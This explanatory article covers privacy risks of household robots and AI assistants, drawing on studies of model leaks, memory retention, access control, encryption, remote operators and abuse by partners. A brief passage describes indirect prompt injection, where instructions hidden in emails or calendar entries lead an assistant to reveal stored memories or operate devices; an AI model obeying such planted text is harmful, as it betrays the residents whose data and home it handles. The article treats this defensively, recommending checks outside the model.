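A robot can also breach someone's privacy by moving things. Shen and colleagues gave 16 models written descriptions of what a robot sees and hears. In one scenario, a person hides a present on a desk, and someone else asks the robot to move everything off it. The models' plans disturbed or revealed the present in 71 to 98 per cent of trials. GPT-5, set to high reasoning, did so in 78 per cent, but when the researchers gave it three actions to choose from, it picked an acceptable one every time. It could evidently recognise a discreet action, but it often didn't plan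 one itself.

*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the descriptions with images, video and sound from a simulator. For example, a character says she doesn't want the children to see her pill bottles, and then someone who didn't hear her asks the robot to move everything to a public cabinet. The models had to pick the two acceptable actions out of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, picked exactly those two in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. But 93 per cent of its selections left the private item alone, so many of its errors came from doing too little of the task.

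In another scenario, a robot delivers water to a resident who is sometimes on the phone. Nine out of ten models chose to start talking to the resident even during a call. Replacing the sound with text hardly changed the models' performance in such tests, so difficulty processing audio was not the main cause of their errors.

### From a text test to a kitchen

| Test | What the models did | Size | Result |
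|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ratrout and colleagues | Answered one person's questions about another | 120 questions, 2 models | Unmentioned traits in 26% and 45% of answers |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Wrote messages using stored facts | 10 profiles, 8 models | 15% to 69% of sensitive facts misplaced at least once |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | Spoke for an employee in group chats | 562 chats, 7 models | Leaks in 39% to 69% of chats |
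| Yang and colleagues (MemJoin) | Did ordinary tasks using memories of several conversations | 288 cases, 6 memory systems | Full disclosure in 6% to 14% of cases |
| Yang and colleagues (access rules) | Guarded data under explicit rules | 26 models | Privacy scores of 77 to 100 |
| Shen and colleagues | Planned tasks around a hidden item, from text | 16 models | Violations in 71% to 98% of trials |
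| Wang and colleagues | Chose actions around a private item, from video and sound | 12 models in the whole study | Best model exactly right in 51% of cases |

The rates cannot be compared because each test counts something different. None of the tests used a real robot in a real home.

Text-only tests apply fairly directly to what a robot says, because its memory is largely text and a language model writes its answers. They don't test how well the robot recognizes who is speaking or listening, because the researchers supply the correct names and a clean transcript. A robot in a kitchen has to identify speakers over a running tap and notice that a child is listening on the stairs. Errors in doing so would add to the failures in the table.

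In other ways, the tests may overstate the danger. Several of them gave the model everything about a person at once, while a product might retrieve only a few relevant facts. Ruzzetti and colleagues counted every disclosure of private information as a leak, but family members happily share a lot of private information with each other. Ruzzetti and colleagues also warn that families may follow more implicit norms than workplaces do, and their test doesn't cover families. Although the figures are good evidence that models can't be relied on to be discreet, they are a poor estimate of how often a particular robot would repeat something it was told in confidence.

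### Drawing out memories and planting instructions

An assistant can reveal a memory without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which an observer tried to tell from routine replies whether a particular memory was in the model's input. One memory, that the user had four days of leave from work, appeared word for word in a reply. Another was never mentioned, but the researchers' method could still detect it more often than chance.

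People who share a device may be able to learn what another user told it just by asking. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that a shared voice assistant could reveal one user's sensitive remark when another user asked about the same conversation.

A person outside the home may be able to influence the assistant too. Many assistants read emails, messages and calendar entries, some of which come from strangers. The language model receives that text along with the resident's request and may treat part of it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It could lead an assistant to disclose something from its memory or operate a connected device. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which malicious instructions led language models to produce plans that a robot could carry out.

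A check outside the language model is the more dependable defence. Ordinary software can control which records the model receives and which actions need a resident's approval. The model then cannot disclose a record it has not received, however persuasive the question or hidden instruction.

### Can recognition, separate memories or refusal help?

About half of the 19 people Bell and colleagues interviewed worried that a shared household robot would leak their data to its other users. One asked whether a roommate with "ill intention" could access sensitive information.

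Voice or face recognition can stop an unknown visitor from getting answers meant for residents, but it does not determine what a recognised person may know. In the virtual-room experiment, the models had everyone's correct name. Qwen never attributed one person's traits to the other, but it still often disclosed traits that the other person had not mentioned.

Recognition systems also sometimes confuse one resident with another. If this happened in one request out of every 100 (an invented rate), a family that made 30 requests a day would see about two mistakes a week. Recognition also adds names to the robot's data on when people are home.

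**Separate memories** for each user are more promising. A design called *AIM* (2026) assigns each private memory to one user and shares only information that someone has marked as shared or that would benefit everyone. The virtual-room experiment suggests that separation could reduce disclosure to the level of guessing. When the model had only the questioner's profile, its disclosure rate was no higher than when it had no profiles at all.

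Withholding the other person's profile also made answers about that person less accurate. Qwen used a correct trait of the person under discussion in 56 per cent of its answers when it had both profiles, but in only 14.5 per cent when it had the questioner's alone. In another 30 per cent, it gave the questioner's own traits instead, so a grandmother who asked the robot what Ben likes to eat might be told her own favourite dinner.

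It is also hard to decide whose memory a fact belongs in. When Ben says, "Mum gets me at half past three," the software may file the remark under Ben, although it reveals where Marta will be. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests whether private facts planted among one user's files end up in another user's memory. Because people disagree about what is private, the test may treat a topic as off limits for one user but not for another.

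*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes giving a household several AI agents, such as a tutor and a household manager, each with its own memory. An agent would ask a family member's permission before passing safety information to another agent. This gives a teenager a say, but teenagers may not feel free to refuse when they depend on the parent who bought the system.

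A simpler-sounding option is for the robot to refuse to discuss anyone's whereabouts. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tried something similar by instructing Qwen to treat each profile as confidential. Disclosure fell from 47.5 to 8.8 per cent on questions about traits the person hadn't mentioned, but Qwen also answered only 20.5 per cent of questions about traits the person had mentioned aloud, down from 75 per cent. A milder instruction, to use only what people had said aloud, kept more of those answers but left disclosure at 24.4 per cent.

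A ban on disclosing whereabouts would also miss indirect questions. Paul might ask how many people to cook for tonight, or whether the grocery order should go ahead next week. The robot would have to refuse whether or not Marta was home. If it said "Marta is upstairs" when she was in and "I can't discuss that" when she was out, Paul could tell from the refusal that she was out. A total ban would frustrate a parent who wants to know whether a child got home, and it would need an exception for emergencies.

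### When the account holder can read the transcripts

Suppose Paul bought the robot while he and Marta lived together, and still has the login. Voice recognition may identify him when he speaks to the robot in the kitchen, but not when he opens the app at his own flat. If the robot keeps a separate memory for each person, it may leave Marta's appointment out of its answers to him, but the app may still list everyone's conversations. He could then read what she told the robot that morning, even if it refuses to tell him where she is.

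Bondu's web console gave parents this kind of access, which is reasonable for the parent of a four-year-old. With two adults, the same feature would give one of them everything the other had confided. A language model that was better at withholding private information could even increase the harm, if Marta heard the robot refuse to answer Paul's questions and concluded that it was safe to confide in.

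## How much does deleting records sooner reduce the risk?

If the robot had deleted Marta's conversation before Paul opened the app, he would have found no mention of the solicitor. Deletion protects against anyone who looks later, including a company employee or a stranger who finds a flaw in the server. How much it helps depends on what that person wants to know and on the retention period, which is how long a company or device keeps a record. Deletion does not stop a neighbour from collecting traffic metadata, because they can do that regardless of what the robot stores.

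### Twenty empty weekdays

Suppose a home was empty at two in the afternoon on all n weekdays in a log. A simple estimate of the probability that it will be empty at two on the next weekday is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is 80 per cent after three weekdays, 86 per cent after five and 95 per cent after twenty.

This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that the home has the same unknown probability p of being empty at that hour every day, and that the days are independent. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that the observer considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing the log. The probability of n empty days in a row is pⁿ, so the estimate is the average of p with each value weighted by pⁿ. This average is the integral of pⁿ⁺¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 2), divided by the integral of pⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1).

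Real households don't fit these assumptions exactly. A child with flu can keep a parent at home all week, so five days from one week are weaker evidence than five independent days. With no log, the formula gives 50 per cent, but a burglar who knew the residents had jobs would start with a higher estimate. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how well the robot detects people.

Marta has Thursdays off, so the chance that her home is empty varies by weekday. An observer who suspected a weekly pattern would have to treat each day of the week separately and would get only one useful observation of each day per week. The table compares a home that is empty at two every weekday with one where the observer can rely only on past Tuesdays.

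| Length of log | Weekdays observed | Chance of being empty next weekday | Tuesdays observed | Chance of being empty next Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 | 86% | 1 | 67% |
| 30 days | About 21 | 96% | 4 | About 83% |
| 60 days | About 43 | 98% | 8 or 9 | About 90% |
| 18 months | About 390 | Over 99% | About 78 | About 99% |

Deleting records sooner hides a weekly pattern much better than a strong daily routine. For a home with a weekly pattern, cutting the log from 18 months to 7 days raises a burglar's estimated risk of finding someone home on a Tuesday from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 3. For a home that is empty every weekday, the risk rises only to 1 in 7.

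Deleting records sooner also limits what someone can learn about the past. By May, a 30-day log contains nothing about a guest who stayed overnight in March, so a jealous former partner could not use it to learn of the visit.

Deleting records sooner is less useful for hiding plans, because one sentence about a holiday can outweigh months of records. If a family had spent every night at home for 18 months, the same rule would put the chance of an empty house tonight at about 1 in 550. Ben's remark that they fly to Portugal on the 20th would outweigh all of those nights. He made it two weeks before the flight, so a 7-day limit would delete the transcript before they left, but Ben is seven and will probably mention the trip again closer to the date.

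### One leak or a month of watching

A retention period limits how far back someone can look when they first gain access, but it doesn't stop them from saving new records while they stay connected. If a robot deletes each record after 7 days and an intruder stays connected for 30, the intruder can collect 37 days of records. Some of the people who broke into Ring accounts had access for that long, and an abusive partner with the app may have it for much longer.

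Deletion helps much more against a single bulk theft. Eiliko's database held 13 million conversations. If every owner had used the robot at a steady rate for a year, a 30-day limit would have cut that to about 1.1 million. The database would still have included every active household, but with about 16 conversations each instead of 190.

### Eighteen months of requests, sixty days of video

Makers keep even similar records for very different lengths of time. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives a default of 18 months for requests to its home voice assistant when the household has turned on voice recognition and activity history. With 18 months of records, someone could be almost certain of a household's usual Tuesday pattern.

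The assistant doesn't need such a long log to follow a conversation. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home context memory expands to 15 mins* (2026), the assistant can use the previous 15 minutes as context, so a user can ask for the kitchen lights and later say "dim it to 50%". The default log is about 50,000 times longer than that. Google also uses the saved activity to improve its services and train AI models, and customers can review it.

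Ring's *Adjusting your video storage time* lists default US video storage periods of 30 days for 4K cameras and 60 days for other Ring models. Customers have to change the period separately for each device. A shorter period applies only to new videos, so customers who want older ones removed sooner have to delete them. Resetting or replacing a camera restores the default.

| Product | Record | Default retention | Other choices |
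|---|---|---|---|
| Google's home assistant | Voice requests | 18 months | 3 or 36 months, no automatic deletion, or history off |
| Google's home cameras | Event history | 30 or 60 days, depending on the plan | A different plan |
| Google's Ask Home | Facts the user asks it to remember | Until the user removes them | Remove individual facts |
| Amazon's Alexa | Recordings and transcripts | No default stated in its privacy FAQ | 3 or 18 months; or no saved recordings, with transcripts for 30 days |
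| Ring | Video | 30 or 60 days in the US | 1 to 180 days |
| ElliQ | Personal information | At least six years after use ends | Withdraw consent |

According to Wccftech's *Alexa Keeps Your Recordings Indefinitely Unless Manually Deleted*, Amazon confirmed in a 2019 letter that it kept recordings and transcripts until customers deleted them. Amazon now offers automatic deletion, but households have to turn it on. Many may leave it off, as most Ring customers did with two-factor authentication while it was optional.

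The humanoid makers are vaguer about how long they keep data. 1X advertises that NEO's memory "retains information to personalize your experience", without saying for how long. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which the American company Figure AI says it will keep personal data "for as long as necessary" for its services or its business purposes. A customer can't tell from these statements whether a company will keep a robot's records for a week or ten years.

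### What survives a deleted transcript

Deleting a transcript doesn't necessarily delete the facts that software has drawn from it. Amazon says that after customers delete their Alexa transcripts, it may still keep information they provided and records of what Alexa did for them, so that Alexa can continue reminders and retain preferences, notes and "information relevant to you". Amazon may also keep AI systems it trained on the deleted data.

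Customers must manage some of these records separately. Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* gives instructions for archiving notes, but not for permanently deleting them or setting an expiry date. Amazon's *Learn How We Use Alexa Geolocation Data And How To Delete It* says that a request to delete location data doesn't remove location-based routines and reminders. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, Alexa+ users can't delete their history by voice and have to use the app or website.

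If Marta's robot worked the same way, she could delete all of Sunday's conversation and still leave "buy a two-week fish feeder" in the reminders. The stored fact about Portugal might survive too. Someone who asked when the house would be empty would get much the same answer as before the deletion.

Google goes further in its Gemini app for phones and computers. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise later answers. Saved instructions remain until the user deletes them, and Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These rules don't cover Google's home speakers. Google does not specify whether the AI-written captions and evening summaries from its home cameras are deleted with the video. A description such as "family loads suitcases into car"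 (an invented example) would be nearly as useful to a burglar as the recording.

AI Andrew, a chatbot on the computer scientist Andrew Ng's website, stores extracted facts (called "Insights" in its privacy terms) separately from conversations. Each one has a confidence score and decays automatically. Decay could remove a preference that nobody has mentioned for months, but it would have to remove a travel plan within days to reduce the risk much.

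A more reliable design would link every fact to the remarks it came from, as GraphProfiler does with online posts. When a user deleted a remark, the software would also delete any fact that had no other source, then rewrite the summaries that used that fact. If Marta had mentioned her shifts in conversations on both Monday and Friday, deleting only Monday's conversation would leave the record of her shifts in place. The app would need to show her the remaining source, or she might think the deletion had failed.

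Even when a company promises to delete everything, deletion takes time. Amazon warns that Alexa may continue to use data while deletion is under way. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* notes that deleted Ring recordings may remain on the company's systems for up to 72 hours. That delay adds little to the archive of past routines a stranger could obtain, but it could cover an entire weekend when the household is away.

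### Moving the memory onto the robot

A robot can process speech on the device, store records there, or do both. A robot that processes speech itself may still upload the transcript, while a cloud service could answer a request and delete the audio immediately. A leak from the maker's servers can expose only what they hold or what passes through them during the attack.

Some companies are moving away from processing on the device. Amazon once let owners of certain Echo speakers process their requests locally. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025 because its generative AI features needed its cloud's computing power. The Independent reports that on-device speech processing has improved substantially but is still less accurate than cloud processing.

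According to the newsletter AI News, 1X says that NEO works locally by default and that sensor data sent to the company's servers to fulfil a request "isn't stored". The newsletter also reports that the robot does not store personal data, which is hard to reconcile with its ability to remember birthdays. Perhaps 1X means only that its servers don't keep personal data and the robot does, but then anyone who got hold of the robot might be able to retrieve it.

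Storing records only on the robot would prevent much of the harm from a flaw like the one in Bondu's web console, but the records could then be taken from the robot itself. A thief could steal it, a second-hand buyer could recover data left behind by a poor reset, and a partner at home could read its memory card or ask it questions. Encrypting the data would help against the thief and the buyer if the key was not stored in readable form beside it, but would not help against a partner who knew the passcode.

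Short retention protects better against the partner, while local storage protects better against the server intruder. A robot could do both by keeping transcripts on the device for a few days and uploading none of them. End-to-end encryption could prevent the maker from reading any backup.

The families in Li and colleagues' design sessions wanted similar controls. The researchers recommend letting users set the retention period and choose to store data only locally. They also recommend using simple sensors, such as motion sensors, rather than cameras and microphones for routine operation. That would keep intimate pictures and conversations out of the record, but a motion sensor's log is almost entirely a record of when people are home. A household worried about burglary would still need the robot to delete those times.

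### Facts without times, plans with expiry dates

A robot can often be useful without remembering when something happened. It needs to know that Ben is allergic to nuts, but not that Marta mentioned it at 7:42 on a Wednesday evening. Removing the time prevents anyone from using a collection of such facts to work out when people were in the kitchen.

Removing times from stored facts works less well when the robot has to use the time. Software could change "Marta collects Ben at 3:30 p.m." to "Marta collects Ben from school", but the robot could no longer remind her when to leave. Reminders have to include times, so anyone who reads the full list can still learn part of the household's routine.

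One possible compromise is for the robot to keep the week of a conversation but not the day or hour. Someone reading the records later would learn that the family had used the robot that week, but could not tell from the date alone that nobody spoke to it on Tuesday afternoons. Google does something similar with location in its Gemini app. Before saving a user's location with the chat history, it replaces the exact position with an area that is larger than three square kilometres and contains at least 1,000 users.

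Travel plans need a different rule. Deleting a plan on the day the family gets home does little to reduce the risk, because by then it is of little use to a burglar. Marta's family will be away for two weeks, and Ben revealed the trip two weeks before departure. A thief who copied the memory on a random day that year would therefore have a 28 in 365 chance, or about 8 per cent, of finding a plan that was still useful. Deleting the plan when they leave, rather than when they return, would halve that chance.

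The robot could delete the details of a trip once the household has left without much inconvenience, since nobody is home to ask about them. Before departure, it could keep "be ready by Saturday morning" and delete the destination and the length of the stay. But the software would have to find every copy, including the one in the fish feeder, and a connected calendar might add the trip back to the robot's memory the next day.

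### What households lose

Some features depend on old records. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* warns that users who choose not to save recordings also lose their Voice IDs, which Alexa uses to recognise who is speaking. An intruder would then find less stored speech, but Alexa could no longer use voices to keep residents' information separate. Storing a small voice model without the recordings used to make it might avoid this conflict, although the model is itself sensitive.

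A robot also needs some records for as long as it works in the home. Amazon stores the map that Astro, its wheeled household robot, uses to navigate. The map contains no pictures or video, so deleting it every week would make the robot less useful while hiding almost nothing about when people are home. A single retention period for all records would therefore be a poor choice.

People can also lose recordings they wanted to keep. A customer complained on Ring's forum that videos of a dog that had died were gone (user_8f98de, 2025, *Ring Home Plan*). The customer had paid for a plan that offered up to 180 days of storage and did not realise the default was 60. A warning before the first deletion, with an option to save selected videos, could have prevented this without keeping every other recording longer.

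The loss could be much more serious for a survivor of abuse. Survivors already struggle to prove what an abuser has done, and they may take months to realise that a partner is watching. A robot that deletes its log of remote connections after a week may delete the only evidence. An abuser who controls the account could choose the shortest retention period for that reason.

Makers could reduce this problem by keeping the log of who used the robot longer than the video it records. An entry showing that Paul's phone opened the camera at 11 p.m. reveals much less about Marta's routine than the video does. A company could keep such entries for a year, stop the account holder from deleting them, and still delete the video after a week. A survivor could also save particular recordings, but if they were stored in the shared account, the abuser would see which ones mattered.

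### The case over Alexa's recordings

In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. In its complaint, the FTC said that even when parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed transcripts of what their children had said from some databases but kept them in others. The government also accused Amazon of failing to honour some requests to delete location data.

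According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the settlement required Amazon to pay the penalty and delete children's profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. The court order also barred the company from misrepresenting how it keeps and deletes voice and location data. The FTC said the order prohibited Amazon from creating or improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

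Amazon replied that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching its children's service, and that parents could control how long it kept recordings or choose not to save any. The case ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the government's account. The case still shows that a delete button is weak evidence of deletion, because a parent who sees a transcript disappear from the app cannot check the company's other databases.

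### A deletion date for children's data

American law now requires companies to set a time limit for keeping children's data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services for children under 13 and other services that know they are collecting a child's data. Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *§ 312.10 Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep personal information collected from a child only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and not indefinitely. The company must have a written policy that states why it collects the data, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

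The ban on indefinite retention is new. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025) explains that the earlier rule already limited companies to what was reasonably necessary, but a "wave of companies" claimed they needed to keep data forever. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, cited five cases, including one against Amazon, which had argued that it needed children's recordings to train its AI. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the amended rule. Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* adds that they must put the retention policy in the online privacy notice, not behind a link.

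A toy like Bondu's dinosaur, for children aged three to nine, clearly falls within the law. Marta's kitchen robot is a harder case if the maker sells it to adults, although the company would find it hard to deny knowing about Ben if a profile gives his age. Marta's remarks about when she picks him up would not count as information collected from a child.

The rule also sets no maximum retention period. A toy maker could keep conversations for 18 months if it could justify doing so. But parents can compare the periods that companies publish, and the FTC can act against a company that keeps data longer than it promised.

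### European limits on storage

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects adults as well as children. Article 5 requires companies to keep data that identifies people no longer than their stated purposes require. Article 25 applies the same principle to default settings, including the storage period, so a company can't meet its duty just by offering a shorter period as an option. Like the American rule, the GDPR lets the company choose the number of days, but the company has to justify its choice.

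The regulation covers extracted facts more broadly because it applies to any information about an identifiable person. "Marta works from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m." is personal data whether it appears in a transcript or in a profile that software wrote. Article 17 gives people a right to have such data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. For people under EU or UK data protection law, Google relies on consent for the Gemini app's memory and voice recognition features.

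These duties fall mainly on companies. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, though other laws may. A maker might have to delete a video after 30 days, but a husband who saved it to his phone on day 29 could still have his copy.

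## Who should have access to a home robot's records by default?

Access rules determine who can use a robot's records before the software deletes them. A husband can save a video 29 days after it was recorded, for example, only if the app lets him open it. Most households will probably keep the maker's default rules, and rules that keep strangers out may do little to protect a resident who has reason to fear the account holder.

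### Checking every request

Authentication checks who is asking for a record, usually with a password or a token, and authorisation checks whether that person is allowed to have that record. DJI's servers and Bondu's console did only the first check.

In a sound design, the maker's server links each robot to its owner's account during setup, but only after someone presses a button on the robot. A serial number isn't enough, because a visitor can copy it. When the app requests a record, the server identifies the account from the request's token, looks up which robots belong to it, and checks whether the account is allowed to access that type of record. If no rule allows the request, the server refuses it.

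The check has to cover live messages, stored files and searches, because an intruder needs only one unchecked route. AI search is safer when the software searches only the records that the account may open. If it searched every customer's transcripts and then discarded those that belong to other people, an error in discarding them would expose those transcripts.

Server checks would not have stopped the people who broke into Ring accounts with stolen passwords, because the server would have treated them as the owners. Requiring a code as well as a password by default would have stopped many of them. However, the group that sent armed police to Ring customers' homes also had those customers' email passwords, so it could have read a code sent by email.

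### What company staff can open

Ring once let every employee view any customer's videos. The encryption it is now introducing is meant to make that impossible. Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) explains that the camera's video gets a new encryption key every five minutes. Ring keeps a copy of each key in an isolated part of its cloud that employees cannot log in to. The system releases a key only to run a feature the customer has turned on, logs each release, and deletes Ring's copy after 24 hours. After that, Ring can process the video only if the customer's app supplies the key.

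For a customer who stores 60 days of video, Ring could therefore open at most one day of it, or less than 2 per cent, without the customer's help. This would greatly reduce what a thief could take in a single break-in to Ring's servers, but an intruder who stayed for a month might be able to collect each day's keys before Ring deleted them.

The encryption hides pictures and sound, but Ring still stores timestamps with the video. If a camera records only when something moves, the timestamps are occupancy data, and someone could study them without opening a recording. On older cameras, encryption starts only when the video reaches Ring's cloud. TechSpot expects the new system to limit what Ring can share with the police.

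A robot maker could give its support staff no access by default and let a customer who wants help allow one employee to see one robot's records for an hour. The women whose recordings a Ring employee watched in 2017 had no way to find out, so customers should also be able to read a log of what support staff opened.

### What end-to-end encryption disables

With end-to-end encryption, only the customer's devices hold the keys, so the company can't open the video. Ring offers this as an option, but customers who choose it lose video search, AI descriptions, alerts that depend on cloud analysis, and the ability to share a camera with another user. They keep live viewing, playback and round-the-clock recording.

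An earlier version of Ring's end-to-end encryption disabled much more, including round-the-clock recording, person detection and live viewing on several phones at once, according to Ring's *Using video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. In 2021, the digital-rights group EFF urged Ring to turn encryption on by default. The Mozilla Foundation has since complained that Ring hides the option behind a setting most people won't know exists.

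If removing shared users leaves only one account that can view the camera, a couple may share its password, and no log could then show which of them was watching.

A companion robot's data is also harder to encrypt than a camera's. If the robot's language model runs in the maker's cloud, the servers there need the user's words in unencrypted form to answer them. The maker could still encrypt the stored transcript with a key that only the user holds, but then the robot could not search its old conversations unless the user's device supplied the key or did the searching. A one-day compromise like Ring's might suit robots better. If the model runs entirely on the robot, end-to-end encryption of any backup is practical.

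Someone in the home may be able to get even the encryption keys. Ring's new system stores a recovery key on compatible cameras by default, though customers can turn this recovery method off. To retrieve the key with a new phone, a person has to sign in to the account and stand near the camera. This protects well against a distant hacker, but a former partner who knows the password could meet both conditions when collecting the children.

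### A stranger at NEO's controls

When the NEO humanoid can't do a chore, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset may see through its cameras and control it. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that operators need the owner's approval and that rings around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active. 1X also promises an app that lets owners set the hours when operators may take over. Other humanoid makers rely on remote operation too. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require it while the robots are in training.

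1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described this to The Wall Street Journal as a "social contract" and said, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a company statement that customers who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". The two statements are consistent if customers can stop 1X from training its AI on the footage but must still let an operator see the room when the robot needs help.

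These promises are not in the contract that early customers accepted. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention remote operators, and they describe product information on the website as a "general illustration", not a warranty. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale before they receive a robot, and 1X may make firmer commitments there.

The owner's approval is not consent from a child, a cleaner or a visiting grandmother. A coloured ring helps only people who can see the robot and know what the colours mean. A better default would be for the robot to announce that a human operator is about to take control, and to let anyone in the room end the session by voice or with a button. The robot should keep a record of who operated it, when, and in which rooms. There is no known case of a NEO operator misusing this access, but 1X has only begun to put the robots in homes.

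### Which earlier leaks would these measures have stopped?

| Measure | Cases it would have stopped | Cases it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A check on every request | DJI Romo, Meari's alerts and picture links, Bondu's console, Miko's open database, probably Eiliko's transcripts | Ring accounts that attackers entered with stolen passwords |
| A second login code by default | Many of the Ring account takeovers | DJI Romo, because Azdoufal used his own valid token |
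| Limits and logs on staff access | The Ring employee who watched women's recordings; possibly the iRobot picture leak | Flaws that let outsiders in |
| End-to-end encryption | Wyze's mix-up, because the wrong customers would have had no keys; viewing by Ring staff | Ross Cairns and the husband in Taiwan, whose own devices would have held the keys |
| Consent for remote operators | None of the known cases | All of them |

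The first measure would have prevented the most leaks, and it costs customers no features.

### British and EU security rules

British law requires very little of this. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose security rules took effect in April 2024, bars makers of connected products from using the same default password for every unit. It also requires them to tell people how to report a security flaw and to publish how long they will provide updates. A company could meet all three requirements and still let any customer's token give access to everyone's robots.

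The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but its main requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. Products will then need protection against unauthorised access and a secure default configuration. The law also covers the maker's own remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so it should cover servers like DJI's. A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

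Under the act, internet-connected toys that speak or film face a stricter procedure because they are classed as "important" products, along with baby monitors and security cameras. Their makers can assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body has to assess it.

The act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. They may not have to report a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has found. Separate EU rules for wireless equipment have required internet-connected products to protect personal data since August 2025.

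The Cyber Resilience Act will also require products to record access to data and to let users permanently erase their data and settings. These are sensible protections against outsiders. But the act lets the user opt out of the recording, and in many homes the account holder will control that setting. A controlling partner who holds the account could turn off the log and erase the robot's data without breaking either rule.

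### What fifteen households asked for

Participants in a 2026 design study by Li and colleagues were as worried about the people they lived with as about the manufacturer. They spent up to two hours with Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, and discussed how it should behave in their own homes. One woman asked how she would know whether someone had left the robot recording so that he could come home and watch what she had done all day.

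Most participants wanted each person to have a separate profile that nobody else could open without permission. About half of the households considered how the robot should deliver private messages. Some wanted it to say only that a message was waiting, and others wanted the message sent to the recipient's phone. Participants also suggested a log of who had used the robot's data and an alert when another person opened its camera.

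Almost every household wanted a physical control, such as a lens cover or an off button. Several people compared the robot to their smart speakers, which they did not trust to stop listening unless they were unplugged.

Agreeing on who should control the robot was harder. One mother suggested sending it to her children's rooms to pester or monitor them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother wondered which of them should be able to turn it back on. Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls, and parents of older children wanted to be able to review the children's conversations.

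Most participants had little or no experience with household robots, so the study shows what people ask for before they own one. After a year with a robot, they may not use controls over its data, and some doubted that they would. One woman said of managing the data, "I don't want to be in charge of that." This is a good argument for safe defaults, because a control that someone must check every night will protect very few people.

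### Accounts, signals and logs for people who live together

*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) reviews research on smart homes and intimate partner violence (IPV). It notes that whoever sets up a device usually becomes its owner, who can read the device's history, manage the other users and remove their access. It recommends giving partners equal power over a shared device.

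Both partners should have an equal right to see who is watching and to stop it, but neither should have a right to read the other's conversations. Letting either partner read everything, or lock the other out, would be unsafe in an abusive relationship. The table sets out defaults that follow this approach.

| Record or function | Who should have it by default |
|---|---|
| A person's conversations and profile | That person; a parent, for a young child |
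| Shared information, such as the chore list | All residents |
| Live video or sound from outside the room | Residents, but only while the robot shows a light and makes a sound |
| The log of remote access | Every resident, on the robot itself |
| Stopping remote access | Anyone in the room, without a password |
| Any of these records for a guest, carer or employee | Nobody, until a resident approves it for a limited time |

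The indicator light should be wired into the camera's and microphone's circuits, so that software can't turn on either one without turning on the light. California has adopted a similar idea for cars. From 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 50* (2025), a connected car must show the people inside when someone outside has accessed its connected service or location, and must let the driver turn off location access without a password.

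A light can't show that someone is reading last week's transcripts, so the log has to record when someone opens old recordings or asks the language model a question, such as when Marta usually leaves for work. Ring's new activity log records when devices gain or lose access to a camera, but not each time someone watches. Nobody can alter the log without detection, but only people with an authorised device can read it, so a resident without a login can't.

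Access should also expire. Ring gives installers a role that ends automatically, and new users can't view recordings made before they joined. If ADT had used a similar role for technicians and told customers about every new user, Telesforo Aviles would have found it much harder to watch the same families for years.

An expiry date on guest access doesn't cut off a partner who has moved out but still owns the account. Everyone's remote access, including the account holder's, could instead lapse each month unless somebody renews it by pressing a button on the robot. An abusive partner who had left would then lose access without the survivor having to do anything. But a daughter who checks on her father from another city would need him, or a visiting carer, to press the button, and an abuser who still visits could press it too.

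For expiry to work, the server has to end access immediately. Alshehri and colleagues cite tests in which 16 of 19 popular smart home devices had trouble removing people's access, even after a password change. The tests are at least six years old, so makers may have fixed those faults.

Personal accounts also offer little protection if an abuser demands the password. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, warned California's senators that an abuser may coerce a victim into accepting surveillance, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 50* (2025).

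### When a safeguard makes things worse

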